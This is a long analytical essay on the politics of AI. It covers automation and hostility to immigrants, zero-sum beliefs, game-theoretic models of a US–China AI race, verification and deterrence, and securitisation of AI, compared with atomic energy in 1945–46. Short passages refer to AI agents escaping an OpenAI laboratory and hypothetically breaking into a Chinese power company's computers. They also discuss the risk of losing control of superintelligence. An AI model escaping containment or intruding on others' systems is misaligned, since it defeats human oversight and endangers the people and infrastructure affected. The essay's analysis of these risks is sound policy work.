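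The statements didn't polarize people either. Battiston and colleagues found that people who began with positive or negative views of the technology shifted more after reading the statement that opposed their initial view. This is some evidence that political argument about AI need not set citizens against each other. But the statements came from a fictitious politician, and none of them blamed immigrants or a rival party.

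### Why the results differ

Jackson and colleagues suggest that the effect of automation depends on how people picture it. A humanoid robot seems like a member of another group, so it reminds people of what humans share. A self-checkout till is a cheaper way to run a shop, and it may make people think about competition for the remaining jobs. Everyone in the game about bonuses already had a job and the robots took nobody's work, whereas unemployment was rising in the 37-country comparison.

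This distinction between salience and job competition doesn't explain the experiments with news articles. Jackson and colleagues made people slightly more tolerant by telling them that robots were taking human jobs, which is an explicit message of job competition. Xu and colleagues adapted those materials for some of their own experiments, including the one in which people became less willing to help outsiders.

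Perhaps tolerance and generosity respond differently. Accepting an immigrant as a neighbour requires little, whereas helping a stranger takes time or money, which people may want to save if they expect hard times. Culture could also matter, and so could chance, because many of these effects are small. Researchers could separate some of these explanations fairly cheaply by giving people in the United States and China the same articles, plus a neutral one, and measuring both tolerance and helping in everyone.

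Reading about job losses is also different from experiencing competition for work. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which participants read forecasts of when machines could replace workers in many professions. Only a forecast for 2060 clearly made them more worried about losing work, possibly because the earlier dates seemed less credible. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,041 British adults in which trying generative AI didn't increase people's sense that their jobs were at risk. It did make them more supportive of progressive social policy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI mainly sets people against one another.

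Blame may connect real job losses to hostility. Jackson and colleagues suggest that unemployed workers who don't realise a machine replaced them may blame immigrants instead. Borwein and colleagues argue that populist parties encouraged this during earlier waves of automation by directing anger towards trade, offshoring and migration. Redirecting anger may be harder with AI because it is constantly in the news. AI also threatens many educated workers, who tend to be more culturally liberal than factory workers and may be less receptive to attacks on immigrants. But people who know that AI took their job can still see an immigrant as a competitor for the next one.

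The voting studies and the 37-country comparison are a better basis for predicting the effects of widespread job loss than studies that briefly reminded people of robots, because they come from places where people were actually losing work. Based on this evidence, hostility seems only slightly more likely to increase than solidarity, since neither source can fully separate the effects of automation from everything else that changed in those places.

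A better test would follow workers while their employers introduced AI. Researchers could persuade a large employer to introduce it at different sites in random order, and randomly vary whether workers at each site receive a clear explanation of how AI is changing the number of jobs. They would measure workers' attitudes to immigrants beforehand and a year later, along with a costly choice such as how to divide a donation between local and immigrant families. If competition for work causes hostility to immigrants, workers at sites where AI reduced the number of jobs should become more hostile whether or not they received the explanation. If misplaced blame causes it, the explanation should prevent most of that hostility. And if a common human identity is stronger than either, workers who know that AI is replacing people should become warmer towards immigrants, even at sites that lost jobs.

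## Zero-sum belief and the argument that a rival will build it first

A worker who blames immigrants for unemployment usually assumes that the number of jobs is fixed, so every job an immigrant gets is one somebody else loses. The hardware shop owner at the town meeting reasoned the same way about tax revenue and the next county. Governments and companies often use similar terms when they claim they must build AI quickly because a rival otherwise will. But this argument doesn't require one country's gain to be another's loss, and some of its best-known critics accept that the rivalry is real.

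### Situations and beliefs

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. It calls a situation with two players *zero-sum* if their payoffs add up to the same amount in every possible outcome:

payoff to A + payoff to B = constant

A situation is zero-sum if the total payoff is fixed, even if that total isn't zero. If two sisters are dividing an inheritance of £100,000 and care only about the money, their shares add up to £100,000 however they divide it, so neither can gain unless the other loses. But if they might go to court and spend £30,000 on lawyers, the total could fall to £70,000. The dispute is then no longer zero-sum, and both may do better by settling, even though each still wants the larger share.

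People can believe a situation is zero-sum when it isn't. The psychologists Patricia Andrews Fearon and Friedrich Götz studied people who see life this way, with data from more than 10,000 participants in six countries. They explain in UBC Psychology's *New research* that this outlook differs from being competitive. People who had it were more willing to use cut-throat tactics, but they also tended to avoid competitions, which competitive people rarely do. Their incomes also grew more slowly, regardless of their starting income. Andrews Fearon and Götz think the belief holds people back by making them refuse useful cooperation. But someone whose income has stopped growing may also have good reason to see life as zero-sum.

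### Who holds the belief, and what goes with it

Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, surveyed about 20,400 US residents between October 2020 and July 2023. Respondents said how far they agreed with four statements:

- If one ethnic group becomes richer, this generally comes at the expense of other groups.
- If people without American citizenship do better economically, this generally comes at the expense of citizens.
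- If one country makes more money from trade, the other country generally makes less.
- If one income class becomes wealthier, this usually comes at the expense of others.

People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others (correlations of 0.29 to 0.57), so the researchers combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1. People with higher scores were more likely to support redistribution to the poor, affirmative action for women and Black Americans, and tighter immigration rules, a combination neither US party offers. Democrats scored somewhat higher overall, but Republicans were more zero-sum about citizenship. The most zero-sum Democrats were unusually likely to have voted for Trump in 2016.

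Some of these links are close to circular, because anyone who thinks the rich gain at others' expense will probably want to tax them. When the researchers left out the statement closest to each policy, the links were about half as strong. They remained after the researchers controlled for party, income and beliefs such as whether success comes from luck or effort.

Family history also predicted zero-sum belief. Respondents who had risen one step above their parents on a five-step income scale scored about 0.02 lower. Immigrants scored lower than other respondents, as did their children and grandchildren to a lesser extent. Black Americans had the highest average score of any racial group, and those with enslaved ancestors scored higher than those without. Slavery enriched some people by taking from others, so the descendants of enslaved people may have learned something accurate about the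 past. In the American Economic Association's *How a win–lose mindset affects political and policy preferences* (2026), Chinoy argues for showing more empathy towards people with this outlook instead of dismissing it as irrational.

Younger Americans scored higher than older ones, perhaps because they grew up in a period of slower growth. International data are consistent with this explanation, but the effect is small. One extra percentage point of annual growth during a person's first 20 years was associated with a score about 0.004 lower.

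None of the four survey statements mentions AI, so any link between zero-sum belief and attitudes to AI is an inference. The effect could also go either way. Someone who agrees with the statement about trade might want to build AI before China does, while someone who agrees with the one about income classes might expect AI companies to get rich at workers' expense and want to slow those companies down. Many people agree with both statements.

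### Two countries, two games

Suppose two countries can each develop advanced AI slowly, with careful testing, or race. Each gets 3 if both go slow and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Country A's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | B goes slow | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slow** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. If B goes slow, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3. If B races, A gets 1 by racing instead of 0. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both countries race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had gone slow.

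Now suppose that unsafe AI is likely to harm the country that builds it too, so a lone racer gets only 2:

| | B goes slow | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slow** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a *stag hunt*, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if nobody runs off after a hare. A now does better by going slow if B goes slow, but still does better by racing if B races. The situation is stable when both go slow and when both race, since neither country would then want to change course alone.

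Neither game is zero-sum. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs add up to 6 if both countries go slow, 4 if one races and 2 if both do. In the stag hunt, they add up to 6 if both go slow and 2 otherwise. In both games, each country does better if both go slow than if both race, so both have a reason to want a deal.

The deal is easier to keep in the stag hunt. Suppose inspectors could prove to A that B was going slow. In the prisoner's dilemma, A could then race and collect 4, so the deal would also need a penalty for cheating that outweighed the extra point. In the stag hunt, the proof would be enough, because A would have nothing to gain by cheating.

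The proof needn't even be complete. If A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will go slow, A expects 3*p* from going slow and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Going slow is better when

3*p* > 1 + *p*, or *p* > ½

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that competition over superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They also argue that the worse a race would be for everyone, the less sure each country needs to be that the other will go slow before doing so itself. In the example, if both countries got only 0.2 from racing together, A would need to be just 17% sure that B would go slow.

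But the required confidence also depends on how bad it is to be left behind. If a country that goes slow while the other races gets −10 instead of 0, and the other payoffs stay as in the second table, A needs to be about 92% sure. People who favour racing think losing to China would be similarly bad. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be "far from perfect", but this doesn't follow just from calling the situation a stag hunt.

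Both tables also treat the countries as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model in which one country can be ahead. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that pausing to maximise safety carries none. A simplified version shows how the calculation works. Suppose two equally capable countries value a safe victory at 1 and a safe defeat at 0. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning later, which is worth 0.5. A country that races alone is sure to win unless there is a catastrophe, which costs it *C*, so it expects

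0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × *C*

Pausing is better if *C* is more than about 2.3, meaning that the catastrophe is more than 2.3 times as bad as victory is good. Anyone who thinks the catastrophe is human extinction will probably accept that, but a government that regards defeat as equally catastrophic may not.

When one country is ahead, the full model allows an outcome missing from the simple games. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and would probably win anyway, while the country behind races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. The leader's pause could then fail even if it was sincere.

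Roussel and colleagues think a mutual pause is becoming more rational because open letters and polls show growing concern about AI. But their model uses the costs that governments perceive, and public opinion is only a rough guide to those. Their preprint hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

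### Would superintelligence give decisive power?

The race argument has four premises: advanced AI will give decisive power to whoever builds it first, the rival is already racing, the rival's victory would be worse than an accident that harmed everyone, and nobody could verify an agreement to hold back. Anyone who rejects even one of these has much less reason to race.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang oppose an all-out race, but they make a strong case for the claim about decisive power in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that superintelligence would speed up every kind of military research at once. It might locate the submarines and mobile launchers that a country relies on to retaliate after a nuclear attack, or produce a defence that stops its missiles. They imagine 10,000 copies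 of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made AI research as a whole only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year, and a rival that started six months behind would in effect be five years behind.

Katzke and Futerman reply that AI would give a decisive advantage only if it improved very suddenly and could defeat nuclear retaliation. If progress were gradual, other countries could keep up, steal the technology or intervene before the leading country became too strong. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure protecting nuclear weapons. Both sides are reasoning about an AI that doesn't exist, so nobody can settle the question by experiment.

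Katzke and Futerman's main objection is that this premise makes racing more dangerous. If American superintelligence would leave China defenceless, China has a strong reason to attack American data centres before the project is finished. They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- China doesn't realise what superintelligence could do. But then China wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no rival to beat.
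- The United States keeps its project secret. But it is hard to hide that much construction and electricity use.
- China expects to have a good chance of winning. But then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

This trap works only if leaders take superintelligence seriously enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists war as one of three dangers of a race, alongside defeat and the loss of human control over AI, but it also gives reasons to doubt that a government would start a preventive war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. If leaders believed in superintelligence enough to subsidise it but not enough to risk a nuclear war, they might race for years without provoking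 an attack. The risk of an attack would rise if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. A race could also worsen a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

### Is China racing?

There is some evidence that China is trying to build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues report that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used his plan to argue that a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

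In *The most dangerous fiction* (2026), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the claim that China is racing to build superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance. He concludes that this narrative is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. They compare this to past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. They also see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. The US government has even let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if it believed it was in a race for survival.

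A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false, though, and a government racing in secret wouldn't announce it. But Wu's roadmap is evidence about one company, and it doesn't show that the Chinese state has made superintelligence an overriding goal, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. People who want to spend heavily or accept extra danger because China is racing should have to provide stronger evidence that it is.

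China has clearer evidence that the United States is racing. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In the stag hunt, statements like these give China less reason to expect American restraint. If China loses enough confidence in that restraint, it will race too, and some Americans' belief that China is racing, though false at first, will become true.

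### Would losing be worse than an accident?

Katzke and Futerman use an example to show how a government could knowingly risk human extinction. Suppose American leaders think that if they build superintelligence, there is a 10% chance they will lose control of it and threaten humanity's survival. If they don't build it, they think there is a 20% chance that China will build it and then either lose control of it or dominate the United States. If the leaders consider domination as bad as extinction, they will build superintelligence because doing so halves the chance of the worst outcome.

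Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials will reason like this, and they compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They contrast it with the caution of the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept a risk of no more than three in a million when scientists feared that the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere.

But extinction would destroy the nation too, along with any chance of recovery, whereas many countries have regained their freedom after years of foreign domination or dictatorship. The best reply is that AI might make escape impossible, because a regime that could watch everyone might never fall. But such a regime could follow an American victory as well as a Chinese one, even if the United States had raced to protect democracy. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people in control of an American superintelligence would have the same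 overwhelming advantage over other Americans, which would make a coup much easier.

A race also probably raises the 10% risk of losing control in the example, because it takes time and money away from safety work. If both countries build superintelligence and each has an independent 10% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 19%.

Even leaders who think domination is as bad as extinction should hold back if that makes the worst outcome less likely. In the example, an agreement that cut the chance of China building superintelligence from 20% to 5% would make holding back the safer choice. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on whether such an agreement could work.

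### Could anyone verify a deal?

Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armies want the abilities it would prohibit, such as hacking. Without a way to check compliance, each side would keep developing them for fear that the other was cheating.

Research on earlier arms control supports some of this pessimism. According to the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, states seldom limit their weapons by treaty, mainly because inspections that reveal enough to detect cheating may also reveal enough to threaten the inspected state's security. AI in general has both of the features that Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found make this problem worst: its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and it is part of everyday economic life.

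Katzke and Futerman accept this about AI in general but think superintelligence is an exception. Developing it would require the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy depends on it yet. They would add whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into the chips, so that cheaters would have to evade several methods at once.

They are probably too optimistic about what satellites can detect. A satellite photograph can show a data centre and its power supply, but not whether the computers inside are training a new AI system or answering customers' questions. They concede that detection will become harder if developers can train AI across many sites or with much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run. A treaty might therefore be enforceable for some years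 and then gradually stop working. Such a treaty could still be worthwhile if researchers used the time to learn how to control superintelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues instead propose a form of deterrence they call *mutual assured AI malfunction*, in which each power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that looked like a bid for dominance. Spies could tamper with the training data, hackers could damage the cooling systems and, as a last resort, missiles could hit the data centre. But a state has to find a dangerous project before it can sabotage it. If intelligence agencies can do that reliably, they can also help to verify a treaty. A government can act on secret intelligence that it would never show to a treaty partner, but it is still inconsistent to assume that spies would detect dangerous projects under deterrence and miss them under a treaty.

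Deterrence also has risks. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think it could slow AI but not stop it permanently. They also warn that if companies protect their systems well enough against hacking and other sabotage, the only deterrent left will be the threat of missile strikes.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman). On 12 September 2026 he published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In it he asked AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them and to coordinate their pace, and he called for global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators whatever other companies did. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised to do the same, and that Elon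 Musk had written "Dario is right".

Evaluators inside a company could find out what its computers are being used for, which satellites can't. If competitors came to trust the evaluators' reports, each could check that the others were slowing down. But the promises are about inspection and don't oblige either company to slow down. Similar promises would also be much harder to make between countries. An American company can take an American evaluator to court for leaking its secrets, but it would have no such protection against a Chinese government inspector. This is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

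Trump played down the calls for a slowdown. Rendall and colleagues include his administration among the critics of regulation who warn about falling behind competitors. Yet on 25 September, after Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement the next day, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). As of early October, the next exchange was due by November.

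The dialogue is evidence that the two governments can cooperate on AI in some ways, but it is hardly evidence that they can verify a deal, because neither talking nor reporting incidents requires inspections. Suppose AI agents escaped from an American laboratory, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into the computers of a Chinese power company. The Chinese government might mistake this for an attack, and a quick explanation would help both governments even if neither trusted the other's account of its research.

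Sharing safety methods doesn't require inspections either. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues argue that countries could share AI safety research in a similar way, since no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. To test whether a deal to slow down is possible, the two governments would have to try something harder, such as declaring their largest training runs and letting each other check a few of them.

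## Treating AI as a matter of national survival

The former air force officer at the town meeting wanted the council to waive its environmental review because China doesn't hold hearings. He may have been right about China, but he was also asking his listeners to give up a rule they would normally insist on, and they might do so if they agreed that survival was at stake. American leaders made similar arguments about atomic energy in 1945 and 1946, and some now make them about AI.

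### Speakers, audiences and emergencies

The political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, a speaker makes a *securitising move* by claiming that something that should be protected (the *referent object*), such as the nation, faces a threat to its existence, and by calling for exceptional measures like secrecy, emergency spending or the suspension of normal procedure. The issue is securitised only if the audience accepts the claim. That audience might be voters, a parliament or a few generals, depending on the country and the measure.

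The theory applies whether or not the threat is real. A government could securitise an asteroid that was about to hit the Earth, and it would be right to do so. Buzan and his colleagues also didn't require anybody to carry out exceptional measures. They thought it was enough if the audience accepted the threat so far that a government could justify them. This is reasonable, since a government may never need the powers it has won, but it makes successful securitisation hard to observe.

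They called the reverse move *desecuritisation*, which means returning an issue to ordinary politics, where people can argue about it and weigh it against other goals. Wæver generally preferred this, because declaring an emergency cuts debate short and governments can use it to expand their power.

Securitising an issue goes beyond having a security concern, because it involves asking for an exemption from the usual rules. A hospital that repairs its software after a hack has a security concern, and so does a parliament that holds hearings and then requires every hospital to do the same, but neither asks for an exemption. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) place a middle category, risk-based language, between emergencies and ordinary politics. Speakers using it describe conditions that could lead to harm and call for precautions such as safety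 margins, while those using threat-based language name an enemy and demand urgent, exceptional action. The paper counts both as securitisation, but under the 1998 definition much of the risk-based kind would be regulation.

The main criticism of the theory is that it pays too much attention to speeches. Didier Bigo, who studied how European states police migration, argued that police forces and border agencies turned migrants into a security matter through their routine work and databases, often without anyone making a dramatic claim for an audience to accept. Guo and Zhang (2026) similarly argue in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* that scholars often neglect what happens after the speech, when officials have to turn a threat into procedures.

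Both criticisms seem right, but they can be taken too far. If every task a government gives to a security agency counts as securitisation, the word no longer distinguishes emergencies from routine government work. It helps to check separately what speakers claimed, which institutions took charge, and whether anyone set aside an ordinary rule.

### Atomic energy in 1945 and 1946

Within about a year of the bombing of Hiroshima, American officials treated atomic energy as both a danger to humanity and a national possession to protect.

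In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy, and in January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up a commission on the subject in its first resolution. Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, chaired a committee to prepare the American position. He relied on consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of their ideas.

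The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 started from the fact that a country needs much the same uranium, plants and skills to fuel a power station as to make a bomb. If countries ran their own plants and inspectors only visited, the inspectors would have to guess what the owners intended. The report therefore proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Any enrichment plant run by a country would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its own soil would not gain a decisive lead.

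President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the UN. In June 1946 Baruch told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", presenting the survival of humanity as what was at stake. He kept most of the report's proposals but added that violators must be punished and that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy atomic weapons first and work out the controls afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. On 1 July, with the talks still under way, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Security Council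 never adopted it.

Baruch's veto clause made it easier for the Soviet Union to refuse the plan, but it probably didn't cause the plan's failure. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945. Even the original report would have required him to let foreign managers run Soviet mines while the United States still had the only bombs. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argues that attempts to protect humanity as a whole have failed mainly because rival great powers put their own security first.

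National control of atomic energy did much better. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill on atomic energy had a section on the "dissemination" of information. In February 1946 the public learned that Soviet spies had been operating in Canada, and senators rewrote the section to cover the "control" of information instead. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covered almost everything about making bombs, producing their raw material or using that material for power. Such information was secret from the moment somebody thought of it, even a private scientist with no government funding. Anyone who passed it on to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

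This mostly fits the theory. Officials described a threat to the nation, and Congress, the audience, accepted restrictions far outside the norm for American science. But the secrecy came first. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, had been secret since 1942, and most members of Congress had voted money for it without knowing what it was, so they can't have accepted an argument for keeping it secret. The Act turned a wartime practice into permanent law, which is closer to Bigo's account. After scientists campaigned against a bill that would have given the army more influence, Congress put a civilian commission in charge, so the exceptional rules came with some ordinary supervision.

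The Act cut Britain off from American nuclear research, although British scientists had helped design the bomb, and in 1947 the British government decided to build its own. The Act didn't prevent a Soviet test in 1949, partly because spies had passed on the most useful designs before it became law. Congress let private companies build reactors in 1954 and allowed closer cooperation with Britain on weapons in 1958. These changes partly desecuritised nuclear technology. Weapon designs are still secret, but nuclear power stations became an ordinary political issue, and by the 1980s a county on Long Island could help to stop one.

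### A prize or a danger

People who say that AI is a matter of survival can mean two quite different things.

| | AI as a prize | AI as a danger |
|---|---|---|
| **What is under threat** | The nation | Humanity |
| **Where the threat comes from** | A rival who gets there first | AI itself, whoever builds it |
| **Typical measures** | Public money, faster permits, secrecy, export controls | Pauses, outside inspection, international agreements |

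The US government has mostly used the first version. In *Winning the Race* (2025), the White House's action plan for AI, President Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Later that year he launched the Genesis Mission, which gives AI a larger role in the national laboratories' research. His order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes a race for global dominance in AI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright compared the mission to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, according to ExecutiveGov. The best-known example of the second version is a one-sentence statement the Center for AI Safety published in 2023, which called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

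The two versions of the threat, that China will win and that an AI will escape human control, often call for opposite policies. Suppose an American laboratory discovers a cheap way to stop AI agents from escaping their tests. If the threat is China, the laboratory should keep the method secret because it would let Chinese companies move faster, but if the threat is an escaped AI, it should share the method with China immediately. Similarly, delaying a new model's release by six months is harmful if the threat is China but may help if the threat is an escaped AI.

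A government can also see AI as a danger to its own country, and the measures it takes in response can protect humanity as well. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of requiring AI companies to protect their models against Chinese theft, which is motivated by national rivalry but also keeps the models away from terrorists. They also point out that the United States ended its biological weapons programme partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, which made everyone safer. They conclude that who or what is said to be under threat matters less than how people describe the threat and which measures they adopt. The atomic case supports this to some extent, because Baruch spoke for humanity but proposed measures that would have left the United States with the only atomic bombs until the end of the process.

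### What researchers find in official texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for these patterns in 25 American documents and statements chosen from government bodies, scientific and technical groups, and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "threat", "regulation" and "adversary", then counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" only 7 times. "Militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times, while "regulation" appeared with "adversary" once. So texts about enemies and texts about rules do seem to use different vocabularies.

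Two official documents illustrate the contrast. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.3% of all the codes and "militarization" 1.6%. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up 3.3% and "militarization" 10.7%, and the commission mentioned China 696 times. Scientists more often described the threat as one to humanity. An exception was the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay was about protecting the "free world" from rivals such as China.

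Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that security bodies use threat language because that is their job, and that the president's party also matters, though they admit their evidence on party is inconclusive. The two documents come from different institutions and different presidencies, and one was published before ChatGPT's release and the other after, so comparing them can't separate these explanations. The researchers also chose government reports that discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so the study can't show how common such language is across government. It also can't show whether the language persuaded any audience.

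Securitisation works differently where the public can't vote a government out. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, examined official Chinese statements and argued that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about falling behind in technology, and the regime's concern for its own security, make the message more persuasive. The audience still matters, because Beijing needs provincial officials and engineers to put real effort into its plans. Zeng warned that the same language could make policy more inward-looking and damage the industry it is supposed to promote. His study predates ChatGPT and the tightest American controls on chip exports. Those controls probably gave Beijing more reason to turn inward, whatever language it used.

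Guo and Zhang compared official texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. They used software to find out which words tend to appear near "safety". The software moved a window of 15 words through each set of texts and scored each pair of words by

NPMI = log[ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ] ÷ −log p(x, y)

where p(x) is the share of windows containing word x, and p(x, y) is the share containing both words. The score is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if neither ever appears without the other. Suppose "safety" is in 10% of windows, "health" in 5% and both in 2%. Chance would put them together in 0.5% of windows, so they meet four times as often as expected, and the score is about 0.35.

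In the European texts, the word most closely tied to "safety" was "health" (0.52). In the American texts it was "robustness" (0.38), followed by "reliability" (0.34). In the Chinese texts, the word most closely tied to *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that, under the name of safety, Europe is regulating a product that needs a certificate, the United States a system that needs to work properly, and China a service that must not disturb social order. They think this difference makes international coordination much harder than a disagreement about values would.

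The European result rests on plenty of text, but the American one is very weak. "Robustness" and "reliability" each seem to have appeared only once in the American texts after processing, because Guo and Zhang count each word in 15 sliding windows, exactly the number that a single appearance would produce. The comparison with China is also uneven, because a Chinese word that covers both safety and national security will naturally have more political neighbours than the English word "safety".

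Guo and Zhang, whose paper is a preprint, also go too far in saying their findings undermine explanations based on rivalry between states, because two governments can define AI safety differently and still compete for the same chips. Guo and Zhang assume, too, that all three have securitised AI. But the EU uses much of what they found in the European texts, such as technical documentation and conformity checks, to regulate lifts and toys. Their evidence fits better with the view that Europe handled a frightening subject through ordinary product law.

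### Perceived danger and support for military AI

In Jungherr and colleagues' nine-country survey, people who saw AI as risky were more supportive of its military use. This is surprising because one might expect warnings about AI to make people want less of it in the army.

Ipsos ran the survey in January 2026 in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. People rated from 1 to 7 how appropriate six military uses of AI were. They also said how far they agreed that AI would cause unemployment, take away control over people's lives, help parties manipulate voters and threaten humanity's existence. Seeing these risks was linked to support for military AI, but only weakly. With other attitudes held constant, someone who scored one point higher on risk was on average 0.10 points more supportive, compared with 0.45 points for seeing benefits in AI and 0.17 points for hawkishness,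 meaning a general willingness to use military force.

Jungherr and colleagues suggest that people want their own army to have a dangerous technology. This follows the logic of a security dilemma, in which each side arms itself because it expects the other to. Another possible explanation, they write, is that people who agree with statements about AI's risks simply think AI is important, and so find more uses for it appropriate.

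Some of the study's other results count against the security dilemma as an explanation. People with little faith in international rules supported military AI less, whereas they should have supported it more if people back it because the world seems dangerous. Trust in China made no clear difference in any of the nine countries, including Taiwan and the United States. But people in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive, as the security dilemma would predict. Perceived benefits, perceived risks, faith in international rules and support for military AI could also rise together simply because some people give high answers to almost any question.

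To help decide between these readings, researchers could show people the same warning about AI, tell half of them that a rival's army is already using AI, and then ask everyone whether their own army should use it. Until somebody does this, campaigners shouldn't assume that frightening people about AI will make them favour restraint.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Events in the United States in autumn 2026 are a good test of whether exceptional measures follow the language of survival.

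The government had already moved partly in that direction in June, when Trump signed an order on advanced AI. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" but says that advanced AI raises new national security considerations. The order set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing the most capable models. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, will use a secret test to decide which models qualify. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes the scheme as a continuation of the voluntary commitments companies made to Biden in 2023, with more emphasis on cybersecurity and national security. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according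 to Fortune (2026).

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports that on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows.

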